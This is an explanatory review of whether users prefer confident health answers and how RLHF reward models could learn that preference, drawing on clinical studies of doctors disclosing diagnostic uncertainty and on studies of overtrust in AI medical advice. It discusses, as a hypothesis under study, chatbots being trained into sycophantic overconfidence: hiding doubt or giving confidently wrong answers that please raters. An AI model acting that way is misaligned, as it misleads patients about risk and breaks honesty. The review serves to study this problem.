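# Whether users prefer confident health answers, and how that preference shapes reward models

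## What counts as a confident health answer, and how do ratings train a chatbot?

By early 2026, more than 40 million people a day were asking OpenAI's ChatGPT about their health, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Chatbots like ChatGPT are built on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next from patterns in a very large body of writing. Developers shape these chatbots partly by asking people to compare answers, then training the program to produce more answers like the ones they chose. If people prefer decisive answers to cautious ones, this training could teach a chatbot to leave out doubts that a patient needs to hear. Medicine, psychology and machine learning are all relevant to this concern, but researchers in the three fields do not always mean the same thing by "confident", "uncertain"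 or "preferred".

### One headache, three answers

Suppose a person asks a chatbot what is causing a headache that has lasted a week. The chatbot might reply that stress is causing it and that paracetamol and rest will clear it up. This is a plain statement, a claim with no phrase that tells the reader how sure the speaker is. Linguists call such phrases epistemic markers. They include strengtheners, which add certainty, such as "I'm certain that", and hedges, which weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call hedges "weakeners" in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of how language models express certainty.

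A longer reply might say that stress is the most likely cause, that nobody can confirm this from a message, and that most headaches pass without treatment. It would then tell the person to see a GP if painkillers aren't helping, to get an urgent appointment if they have vomiting, vision problems or a sore scalp, and to call an ambulance if the pain suddenly becomes extreme or they develop confusion or weakness. These thresholds follow *Headaches*, a public advice page from the NHS, the British health service.

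Doctors call this safety-netting: telling a patient what to watch for and when to seek help if the likely explanation is wrong. Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs’ communication of advice to facilitate patients’ self-care and prompt follow-up*, trace the term to Roger Neighbour, who in 1987 proposed that a GP making a preliminary diagnosis should ask what will happen if it is right, how the GP would know if it is wrong, and what to do then. A Swedish interview study, *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, lists four things to tell the patient: that some doubt remains, how the illness is expected to progress, which symptoms matter, and when and how to get help. The definition in *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care* is stricter in requiring a contingency plan of the form "if x happens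 then do y", so a routine check in two weeks counts as follow-up, not safety-netting. The bare hedge doesn't meet this definition, because it tells the reader that there is doubt but not how to act on it.

The safety-netted answer is hard to classify as sure or unsure because it expresses doubt about the diagnosis but gives firm instructions. An answer that contains a hedge can therefore still be high in assertiveness, which is how authoritative the whole answer sounds, regardless of its accuracy. Researchers who count hedges may well classify this answer as unsure, while those who ask people to rate its tone classify it as confident.

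### Wording, accuracy and calibration

All three answers name stress. If the real cause is something else on the NHS list, such as taking too many painkillers, all three point to the wrong cause and differ only in how well they prepare the reader for that possibility. A claim is accurate if it is true. Calibration is how closely a speaker's expressed confidence matches how often they are right, so it can't be judged from one answer. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten such days, so a single dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong.

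*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers can read a chatbot's confidence from either the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces or the confidence stated in the answer. A patient normally sees only the stated confidence.

The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

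$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Take 100 invented answers about headaches:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |

The error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points, and all of it comes from overconfidence in the larger group.

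A low calibration error does not guarantee useful answers. The same chatbot is right 66 times in 100, so it could attach "66% sure" to every reply and bring its calibration error to zero, but the patient would not know which third of the replies to doubt. Leng and colleagues also report a measure that detects this problem, the chance that a correct answer carries higher confidence than a wrong one.

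Confidence is also hard to measure in ordinary language, because "may be" corresponds to no fixed percentage and a plain statement has no expression of certainty to convert into one. Zhou and colleagues address this by studying linguistic calibration, which uses the confidence people perceive in a phrase as its measure.

### Where the doubt comes from

A chatbot may have reason to doubt its answer about a headache because the person left something out, it doesn't know something a textbook would cover, or medicine has no firm answer. The right way to hedge depends on the reason.

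Missing facts about the patient are the easiest source of doubt to overlook. The question "What should I take for a headache?" is clear, and the medical knowledge needed to answer it exists. Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) use this question in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* to show that the right reply depends on whether the person is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or has liver disease. More medical training, a literature search or a rewording of the question would not give the model that information. Often only the patient can supply it. The model should therefore ask a question or give a conditional answer, such as "If you take a blood thinner, speak to a pharmacist before using ibuprofen." Replying "I'm not sure" would be true but less useful, because one question might remove the doubt.

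When a chatbot lacks information that doctors have, it should look it up. Abbasian and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a model learned in training from external knowledge, such as clinical guidelines and drug databases, which a chatbot can retrieve. If it cannot retrieve them, it can hedge honestly by saying that it lacks the information and referring the person to a source that has it. Telling the person that doctors do not know would be false.

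Uncertainty that comes from the limits of medicine calls for a different kind of hedge. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* describes a scheme by Han and colleagues that separates known odds (probability), imprecise odds (ambiguity) and odds that depend on many factors, often unknown ones (complexity). As an example of known odds, about 3% of emergency patients whose headache comes with warning signs have an underlying cause, according to the Danish Headache Society's *Reference programme* (2020). Before any tests, a doctor can tell such a patient the odds but not whether they have an underlying cause, and safety-netting addresses that doubt. When the studies are too limited to give odds, a percentage would be falsely precise, and it is better to explain how far the evidence goes.

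These distinctions are older than chatbots. *'I was a bit hasty … I was a young resident!'* summarises the work of Renée Fox, who separated a doctor's own ignorance from the limits of medical knowledge and added a third type of uncertainty, the inability to tell which of the two is at work. The third type matters for chatbots because a chatbot cannot choose the right hedge if it cannot tell gaps in its own knowledge from gaps in medical knowledge. HealthBench, a large set of medical conversations for testing chatbots, uses a coarser division. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians tagged its prompts as having reducible uncertainty (missing context or ambiguous phrasing), only irreducible uncertainty (real medical ambiguity), or none. The tags describe the question, so they do not cover a model's own ignorance.

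Test designers also disagree about what counts as admitting doubt. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) credits an answer that notes the missing information, expresses suitable uncertainty or asks a clarifying question. *Green Shielding* (2026) requires an explicit statement that the diagnosis is uncertain, and a list of possible diagnoses does not qualify. "It could be stress, dehydration or eyestrain" would fail that test, though many readers would call it cautious.

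### Choosing, being satisfied, trusting and relying

Suppose the person with the headache sees the plain answer and the safety-netted answer side by side and picks the plain one. That choice records only which of the two looked better. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It may only be clearer or less wrong than the other, and both may be bad.

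Satisfaction concerns one answer on its own, so someone can prefer one headache answer to another and be unhappy with both. It is usually measured with a rating scale or a thumbs-up button. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes a similar measure in which labelers scored the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. These scores were separate from the rankings that trained the reward model.

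Trust is the belief that a chatbot is competent and honest enough to consult again. Reliance is acting on its answer, and it becomes overreliance when the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure reliance by having people decide whether to use a chatbot's answer or look the matter up themselves.

The four measures can differ within one person. Someone may choose the plain answer, like it, and still ring the surgery. Another person may find the safety-netted answer tiresome but follow every instruction in it. The standard training method uses people's choices, but what happens to a patient depends much more on reliance, so a result about one measure cannot simply stand in for a result about another.

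### From a choice to a score

Developers use ratings to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues set out the classic version. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, and trained a language model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. These pairs are called preference data. Some developers also ask how strongly a rater prefers the winner, but Lambert notes that they commonly reduce the response to a win or loss before training. After that, a preference for an answer that is slightly nicer to read counts as much as a preference for one that is much safer for the patient.

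The next step is to fit a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. The standard approach borrows the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which gives each answer a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that answer 1 beats answer 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ gives

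$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any score difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters; adding ten points to every score changes nothing. For each pair, the loss that training tries to reduce is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\bigr)$$

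Suppose the reward model scores the plain headache answer 1.5 and the safety-netted answer 0.5. The difference of 1 implies a 73% chance that a rater picks the plain answer. If the rater does, the loss is 0.31. If the rater picks the safety-netted answer, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards each other. The loss depends only on the two scores and the rater's choice, so it is the same whatever caused the headache.

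Under this loss, a slight preference among raters could also become a lasting advantage in score. If 60 out of 100 raters chose the plain answer, the average loss would be lowest when the reward model scored that answer log(60/40), or about 0.41 points, above the other.

In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score as the chatbot drifts from its starting version, to limit over-optimisation. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If two answers differed only in the 0.41-point bonus, best-of-N would always keep the plain one, even though 40 in 100 raters preferred the other.

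The 2022 recipe explains the mechanism, but it doesn't cover all the training a current chatbot receives. Lambert writes that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Some developers train directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Other AI models now make some of the judgments that people once made, and the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest systems is not public.

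### The causal chain

The hypothesis is that people prefer confident answers, reward models learn this preference from their ratings, and training a chatbot to score well on the reward model strengthens it, so users receive health answers that hide doubt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general hypothesis that training on human judgments may exploit flaws in those judgments and produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

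Users' preference for confident health answers might not carry over to the reward model, for several reasons. Raters work under instructions, which can change what they reward. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when gathering training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Their labelers also judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and a paid rater may want something different from an answer than a worried patient does. The study had no separate category for health. Nearly half of the prompts behind the reward model asked for generated text such as stories, and about an eighth were open questions, so a preference learned from these prompts would have to carry over to medical advice.

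Overconfidence may also have other causes, including confident prose in the text a model was first trained on. A chatbot that sounds too sure about a headache is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that raters' preferences caused the overconfidence.

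## How do patients react when a doctor admits uncertainty?

Clinical researchers have measured how patients react when a doctor says "I'm not sure." These studies are the most direct test of the first link in the causal chain, the claim that people with a health worry prefer a confident answer. The results only partly support that claim. Patients' reactions depended heavily on how the doctor worded the doubt and what else the doctor said.

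### Nineteen studies, mixed reactions

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on what primary care doctors say when they can't settle on a diagnosis, and how patients respond. From 1,281 search results, the review included 19 studies: ten qualitative, six quantitative and three mixed-methods. The studies covered 6,037 patients, but 4,746 of them came from one American survey. Study quality varied widely, with scores from 19% to 88% of the maximum.

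The reviewers divide doctors' wording into explicit disclosure, implicit disclosure and omission. In explicit disclosure, the doctor states the doubt outright, as in "I don't know what's causing your headache". In implicit disclosure, the patient has to infer the doubt from words such as "probably" and "might", or from a list of possible causes. In omission, the doctor has doubts but doesn't mention them, so the patient hears a plain statement.

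Explicit and implicit disclosure each drew good reactions in some studies and bad ones in others. Patients responded well more consistently when the doctor showed empathy, gave them information or explained what would happen next. None of the 19 studies described how omission affected patients' experience of care. This is a serious gap, because an unsure doctor who omits the uncertainty gives the patient a confident answer.

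Some of the patient reactions in the review are also second-hand, reported by clinicians. The finding that honest disclosure builds trust comes partly from *Pediatric clinician perspectives on communicating diagnostic uncertainty* (Meyer, Giardina and colleagues, 2019), which is based on interviews with 18 clinicians about how they talk to parents. The idea that uncertainty leaves patients dissatisfied or confused comes from a questionnaire that 428 doctors filled in. Going by the review's table, only six of the 19 studies quantified how patients themselves felt.

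Researchers also lack a shared definition of diagnostic uncertainty. Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017), in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, read 123 articles on the subject and found that none defined it. They proposed defining it as a clinician's own sense of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. Under that definition, a patient can react only to the uncertainty that the doctor shows. Cox, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*, reviewed 16 papers, found mixed effects as well, and thought that inconsistent definitions might explain some of the disagreement.

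### When the doctor says "I don't know"

A 2002 questionnaire study by Ogden and colleagues, which both reviews cover, provides some of the clearest evidence that admitting doubt can backfire. Sixty-six GPs and 550 patients in south-east England considered 14 ways a doctor might show uncertainty and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident each would leave the patient. Eight were actions, such as looking something up or asking a colleague, and six were phrases, including "I don't know" and "I haven't come across this before".

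Patients thought it harmless or even helpful for a doctor to consult a book or a computer, but they had less confidence in a doctor who asked a nurse for advice. Phrases such as "Let's see what happens" did the most harm. According to Cox and colleagues' 2021 review, patients rated these phrases as more damaging than the GPs expected. The patients who reacted worst were younger, of lower social class and newer to their GP.

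However, these patients rated the phrases alone, without an examination, explanation or plan. Some of the phrases also admit that the doctor lacks knowledge, which patients may reasonably judge more harshly than a limit in what medicine knows. A GP who has never come across a condition may be the wrong person to ask about it, but another doctor couldn't do any better with a headache that no test can explain.

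In *Patient perspectives on how physicians communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Bhise, Meyer and Menon (2018) randomly assigned 71 American parents to read one of three versions of a scenario in which a doctor was unsure why a child had abdominal pain. The doctor either said they were "not sure" of the diagnosis, gave a broad list of possible causes, or named the most likely ones. Parents who read the "not sure" version thought the doctor less competent, had less trust and confidence in the doctor, and were less inclined to follow the doctor's instructions. The other two versions did about equally well.

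The experiment compared three ways for a doctor to express uncertainty and found that parents disliked the most explicit one. No version of the doctor was certain, so the result doesn't show whether parents would have preferred a doctor who simply named a disease. With about 24 parents per version, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the list and the most likely diagnoses.

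The doctor's sex may matter too, though the evidence conflicts. *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction* (Cousin and colleagues, 2013) combined a vignette survey of 120 volunteers with recordings of 69 patients visiting 36 Swiss GPs. Satisfaction fell only when a female doctor expressed uncertainty to a male patient. *Is it good to express uncertainty to a patient?* (Blanch, Hall and colleagues, 2009) had found nearly the reverse. In that study, 244 volunteers standing in for patients watched recordings of medical students and were less satisfied with those who expressed more uncertainty, particularly male students. These findings are weak evidence for a general rule, because the difference changes direction between studies and the 69 real patients in the Swiss study averaged only about 17 for each of the four pairings of doctor and patient by sex.

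### Recorded consultations

Patients react less negatively in studies of real visits. Gordon and colleagues, in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters* (2000), taped 216 patients seeing 43 doctors at an American general medicine clinic. The doctors voiced uncertainty in 71% of visits, and patients were more satisfied when the doctors did so.

Doctors who admitted more doubt also said more positive things, gave more information and did more to treat the patient as a partner, all of which were linked to higher satisfaction. Once Gordon and colleagues accounted for those habits, uncertainty had no separate link with satisfaction. Most likely, patients liked the way these doctors talked and did not hold the doubt against them.

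A larger American study by Epstein and colleagues (2007) also found no penalty for admitting uncertainty. Actors posing as patients made unannounced visits to 100 doctors and asked whether their symptoms could be something serious. "I don't know" was the rarest kind of reply, and doctors who gave it got no lower ratings for trust or satisfaction. The ratings came from about 50 of each doctor's real patients, who had not heard the exchange with the actor. The study therefore shows that patients don't give lower overall ratings to doctors who sometimes say "I don't know", but it provides little evidence about how a patient feels on hearing those words.

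A Dutch study of 82 patients and 18 GPs, which Dahm and colleagues also include, tested more directly whether wording was related to patients' anxiety. The researchers counted implicit hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" in filmed consultations and found no relationship.

### Two versions of the same consultation

In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025) compared a doctor's explanation that expressed doubt with one that didn't, which most earlier work had not done. They filmed both versions for two complaints, a headache and a change in bowel habit, and kept the rest of the consultation as constant as they could. Each of 111 members of the UK public watched both versions for one complaint, in random order, then chose the one they preferred.

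In the high-uncertainty version, the doctor expressed doubt both implicitly and explicitly. Participants' comments on the videos suggest that the doctor named diseases such as cancer, called them unlikely without completely ruling them out, and offered the patient with the headache a lumbar puncture if they had to come back. In the low-uncertainty version, the doctor acknowledged no doubt about the diagnosis, referred to "sinister illnesses" in general terms, and made it clear that there was nothing to worry about, but still told the patient they could return.

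Seventy-one of the 111 participants (64%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) preferred the doctor who expressed more uncertainty. The share was 39 of 57 for the headache and 32 of 54 for the bowel complaint, a difference that could be due to chance. Education, previous experience of the complaint and a questionnaire score for intolerance of uncertainty did not predict which video participants preferred.

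The preferred version was also the more worrying one. On a scale from 0 to 10, it raised worry by an average of 1.14 points. Participants rated the two doctors about the same on everything else that the researchers could analyse:

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Change with the high-uncertainty doctor | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | +1.14 | 0.42 to 1.85 |
| Satisfaction | +0.21 | −0.35 to 0.78 |
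| Doctor's competence | +0.35 | −0.06 to 0.77 |
| Trust in the doctor | +0.17 | −0.30 to 0.65 |
| Wish for more tests | +0.31 | −0.70 to 1.31 |
| Likelihood of seeking help if symptoms persist | +0.31 | −0.23 to 0.84 |

People who chose the uncertain doctor most commonly did so because they wanted to be better informed. They liked following the doctor's reasoning and learning why a test had or hadn't been done. Some saw the doctor's doubt as a sign of honesty. Others were reassured to hear the doctor mention cancer, because they would have thought of it anyway and wondered whether anyone had checked. A few felt that being informed was worth the extra worry, including one who wrote, "I would always rather know the full truth".

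People who preferred the more certain doctor often disliked the same features that others had liked. They found the "what ifs" frightening or confusing, did not want so much detail, or thought that offering another test later showed a lack of confidence. One person was unnerved that the doctor called cancer unlikely but did not rule it out.

This is the best evidence here against the idea that patients simply prefer a confident doctor, but an important weakness is that the uncertain doctor also gave more information. Participants who wanted an explanation of the scan had to choose the video with more doubt in it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the doubt from the effect of the explanation. Participants might have preferred a confident doctor who explained just as much. The sample was also unusual, since two-thirds were aged 50 or over and more than three-quarters had a degree,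 and participants were judging a doctor's monologue about someone else's symptoms.

Choosing between two versions of an explanation produces the same kind of preference data used to train chatbots. Satisfaction ratings barely differed between the doctors, but 71 of the 111 choices favoured the more uncertain explanation. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices alone would score that explanation about 0.57 points higher, since log(71/40) is 0.57. Training a chatbot on these choices would therefore push it towards expressing doubt, at least when the doubt comes with a fuller explanation.

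### Why the results conflict

Wording explains part of the disagreement. In the 2018 experiment, parents responded worse to "I'm not sure" than to a list of possible causes or a "most likely" diagnosis. But whether a phrase is explicit or implicit doesn't reliably predict how patients react. Dahm and colleagues class "Let's see what happens" as implicit, and it was one of the phrases that Ogden's patients disliked most. It is vague about the cause and gives the patient nothing to do, which may matter more than how openly it admits doubt. Vagueness and a lack of advice could also matter more than the admission of doubt when a chatbot says "I'm not sure, but".

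Patients may also prefer implicit wording because some of them don't hear it as doubt. According to Pighin and Bonnefon (2011), people who thought a doctor was calling bad news "possible" out of tact considered it very likely, while others did not think it especially likely. A doctor who says that a tumour is possible, meaning only that nobody has ruled it out, could therefore alarm one patient and leave another untroubled.

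Researchers have also defined expressions of uncertainty differently. Gordon and colleagues left out indirect expressions, such as a "good chance" that a result is normal, because coders could not identify them reliably. Cousin and colleagues included them, along with conditional sentences such as "If you feel better in a week…", so ordinary advice about what to do next could count as uncertainty.

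What else the doctor says and does may matter even more. Ogden's questionnaire gave patients only the phrase to judge. Gordon's patients heard doubt from a doctor who also gave them information and involved them in decisions, and the uncertain doctor in the 2025 videos explained which diseases were unlikely and what could happen next. Patients reacted more favorably in the studies where the doctor explained more, although no experiment has varied the explanation and the doubt separately.

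Real patients may also be more forgiving than people asked to imagine a visit, because many already know their doctor. Ogden's patients were less troubled by uncertainty when they had known their GP for longer. A patient at a first appointment has less reason to assume an unsure doctor is good. But patients who dislike a doctor's style can leave, so those who stay may never have minded it.

The result could reverse if patients were asked later. All of these studies measured reactions to the conversation before anyone knew whether the diagnosis was right. A doctor who confidently blames stress for a headache may get a good rating that afternoon but lose the patient's trust if a scan later finds a tumour. Some doctors in the next study gave this risk as a reason to mention unlikely diseases early. No experiment here followed patients long enough to see whether their reactions changed.

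### What doctors say, and why

In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 UK hospital doctors four written cases that involved real doubt and asked them to explain each one as they would to a typical patient. In one case, a man had a sudden severe headache, and a normal brain scan made a bleed very unlikely but did not rule it out completely.

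Only one of the 36 doctors said outright that the scan was not 100% sensitive. A quarter admitted that they had no clear cause for the headache, while 28% offered a harmless explanation, such as migraine, that the evidence did not establish. When a man's bowel symptoms were probably due to irritable bowel syndrome, half presented that diagnosis as definite and one said that it might be wrong. In a case of anaemia, 83% named a harmless cause and only 42% mentioned cancer, although they were ordering tests partly to look for it.

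The doctors often wanted to avoid frightening patients and to keep their trust, but they disagreed about whether openness would help. Most thought naming an unlikely cancer would frighten the patient for no good reason. A few thought leaving it out would be more frightening, because relatives would ask about it or the patient would find it online. Some believed openness builds trust, while others feared it would make them look incompetent. One doctor saw no point in sending someone home worried about a false negative. Another expected to lose a patient's confidence if cancer turned up later and nobody had mentioned it.

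They also worried that they would overload patients with technical detail and lead them to demand unnecessary tests. GPs in earlier studies gave similar reasons, adding that appointments are short and some patients want "black and white answers". Most of the 36 had no formal training in communicating an uncertain diagnosis, and several said medical school had taught them to deliver a diagnosis rather than explain the lack of one.

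There is little good evidence that doctors who are comfortable with uncertainty talk about it more. In *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, Hillen, Nijskens and colleagues (2025) recorded 37 Dutch trainee doctors, each seeing the same actor playing an 80-year-old with anaemia. The trainees expressed uncertainty an average of 14 times per consultation, two-thirds of the time implicitly. The study found no relationship between their tolerance of uncertainty, measured by questionnaire, and how they communicated it. However, the coders often disagreed about what to count, which could have hidden a real link.

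*Physicians' reactions to uncertainty* likewise reports that different factors are associated with doctors' anxiety about uncertainty and their reluctance to disclose it. Of the two, only reluctance predicts behaviour. In Gordon's recordings, doctors who described themselves as reluctant to disclose uncertainty expressed it less often.

For the same reason, patients' ratings of doctors who tolerate uncertainty can't show whether patients like doctors to admit it. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (Begin, Hidrue and colleagues, 2022) matched survey answers from 217 doctors at a Boston hospital with their patients' ratings. About 86% of patients gave the top overall rating to doctors with high tolerance for uncertainty, compared with 82% for doctors with low tolerance. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap could have been due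 to chance. The survey didn't record what any of the doctors told their patients.

### Safety-netting with and without the doubt

A doctor can tell a patient when to come back, which is called safety-netting, without mentioning any doubt. Telling someone to return if a headache gets worse implies that the first explanation may be wrong, but the patient has to work that out. Most of the doctors in Cox and colleagues' 2024 study gave this kind of advice. In the headache case, 77% told the patient when to return without mentioning that they might have missed something, and one doctor gave that possibility as the reason to return.

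Patients may follow the instruction better if they know why it matters, which is a reason to tell them more. One doctor mentioned cancer when ordering tests so that patients would chase the results if the hospital lost track of them. In the 2025 video study, a few participants said the uncertain doctor would make them more likely to return, including one who "would have wavered" after the confident version. But the average difference between the two versions was too small to distinguish from zero. Most participants already rated themselves very likely to go back, which left little room for improvement, and giving a rating on a screen involves none of the travel, lost pay or embarrassment that a real visit can.

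Studies of diagnoses that went wrong suggest that patients may get the right diagnosis later when doctors don't say that the first one is uncertain. Cox and colleagues' 2021 review describes interviews with 27 people who learned they had cancer only after going to an emergency department. Some had heard from a GP that their symptoms had a harmless cause, with no mention of alternatives, and kept believing this as the symptoms continued. In an Australian study of 142 diagnostic incidents, one patient's appendicitis was diagnosed late because nobody had made it clear that an initial diagnosis of gastroenteritis was provisional.

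Poor communication with the patient about further assessment was the main factor in only five of those 142 incidents. Both studies also started from cases that had gone badly and left out everyone who received the same reassurance and got better, so they show how a confident label can delay a return visit but not how often it does.

### Should the doctor say it?

One argument for doctors to limit what they say about uncertainty is that it can harm patients. Doctors have long claimed a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that they reasonably believe would cause a patient serious harm. Doubt about a diagnosis can frighten patients, and some find the detail useless. Too much detail may even leave them less able to decide for themselves, since autonomy depends on understanding. If worried patients press for more scans, they take on the risks of those tests and use resources that other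 patients need.

The main argument for admitting uncertainty is respect for autonomy. A patient who believes the diagnosis is settled can't make an informed choice about waiting, having another test or coming back. The UK's General Medical Council tells doctors to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. The UK Supreme Court's 2015 Montgomery decision requires doctors to disclose material risks of treatment, but legal scholars disagree about whether that duty extends to doubts about the diagnosis. In Jandre, a 2012 Wisconsin case, the court held that a doctor could have such a duty.

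The evidence on patients weakens the argument from harm but does not refute it. An average increase of one point in worry on a ten-point scale matters, but it falls well short of the serious harm that therapeutic privilege requires. The 2025 experiment also gives little support to the fear that admitting uncertainty loses patients' trust. Ogden's results and the 2018 vignettes give it more support, but they are better reasons to avoid a bare "I don't know" than to hide the doubt.

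Cox and colleagues conclude in their 2025 paper that doctors should lean towards disclosing uncertainty unless a patient has made it clear that they don't want to hear it. They argue partly that disclosure will produce the best outcome for the majority, because most people preferred the uncertain doctor. This is weaker than their argument from autonomy, because the 71 to 40 split doesn't show how much the choice mattered to each person, and the harm to a badly frightened minority could outweigh the benefit to a mildly pleased majority. The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on the split and would still apply if most patients disliked hearing about doubt.

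Their fairness argument is stronger. A doctor who waits for questions will tell more to the patients who ask them, and the doctors in Gordon's study expressed more uncertainty to patients who were better educated and asked more questions. Guessing from a patient's age or background is no better, since neither reliably predicts what they want to know. Asking patients directly helps, but only with doubts they already know about. For example, someone who doesn't know that a brain scan can miss a bleed has no reason to ask whether theirs did.

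## Do people rate assertive answers higher, even when they are wrong?

People rating a chatbot's health answer usually have only the text to judge. Those without medical knowledge may take an assertive tone as a sign that the answer is correct, and so rate confident mistakes highly. In health studies, lay people have given high scores to answers that physicians considered inaccurate, but it is much less clear that assertiveness was the reason. The most direct experiment on that question used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides rather than health answers.

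### Inaccurate answers that people trusted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 online participants to judge written answers to medical questions. The researchers took 150 questions, each with a doctor's reply, from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined ratings put 56% of the AI answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

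The researchers picked 30 AI answers from each group and 30 doctors' answers, and ran three experiments with about 100 participants each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants imagined they were the patient and each read ten answers without knowing the source.

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctor |
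|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would look for more information (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI answers higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and satisfaction, and these differences were statistically significant. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. What they said they would do next did not differ significantly, so there is no good evidence that inaccuracy made them less willing to follow the advice.

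However, some of the "low accuracy" answers may have contained no clear mistake, because an answer fell into that group if one physician said "yes" and three said "maybe". The researchers also didn't sort the doctors' answers by accuracy. Six other physicians rated answers from both sources without knowing which was which, and found no reliable difference in accuracy. If many of the doctors' answers were also low in accuracy, matching their scores is less impressive than it sounds.

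### What else differed between the answers

Shekar and colleagues compared doctors' answers with AI answers, but did not vary how confident the answers sounded. The five examples they print suggest that the AI may have hedged more than the doctors. When someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin, the doctor's reply began with "No", while GPT-3 replied that surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". GPT-3 also told someone who asked about medical marijuana and heart medication that there was no definitive answer. Five examples can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that people rated the AI answers higher because they sounded surer.

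Length does not obviously explain the ratings either. The doctors' answers averaged 47 words, the high-accuracy AI answers 44 and the low-accuracy ones 40, differences that could be due to chance. Clarity is a more plausible explanation. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, scoring them 3.97 out of 5 against 4.58 and 4.48 for the two AI groups, and some of the printed replies contain typing errors and unexplained abbreviations. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, adds that doctors on such forums usually volunteer their time and may not give their most thorough answers. The accurate and inaccurate AI answers were also about different problems, because GPT-3 answered each question only once.

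In other comparisons, length and completeness are harder to rule out as reasons for the ratings. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots wrote longer, more detailed replies. Physicians often began with a series of questions, while chatbots listed possible explanations from most to least likely. Asking for missing facts may be the right response to an incomplete question, but a rater who sees only the first reply could easily mark it unhelpful. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that people often judged AI answers more complete than physicians' answers and liked the extra detail.

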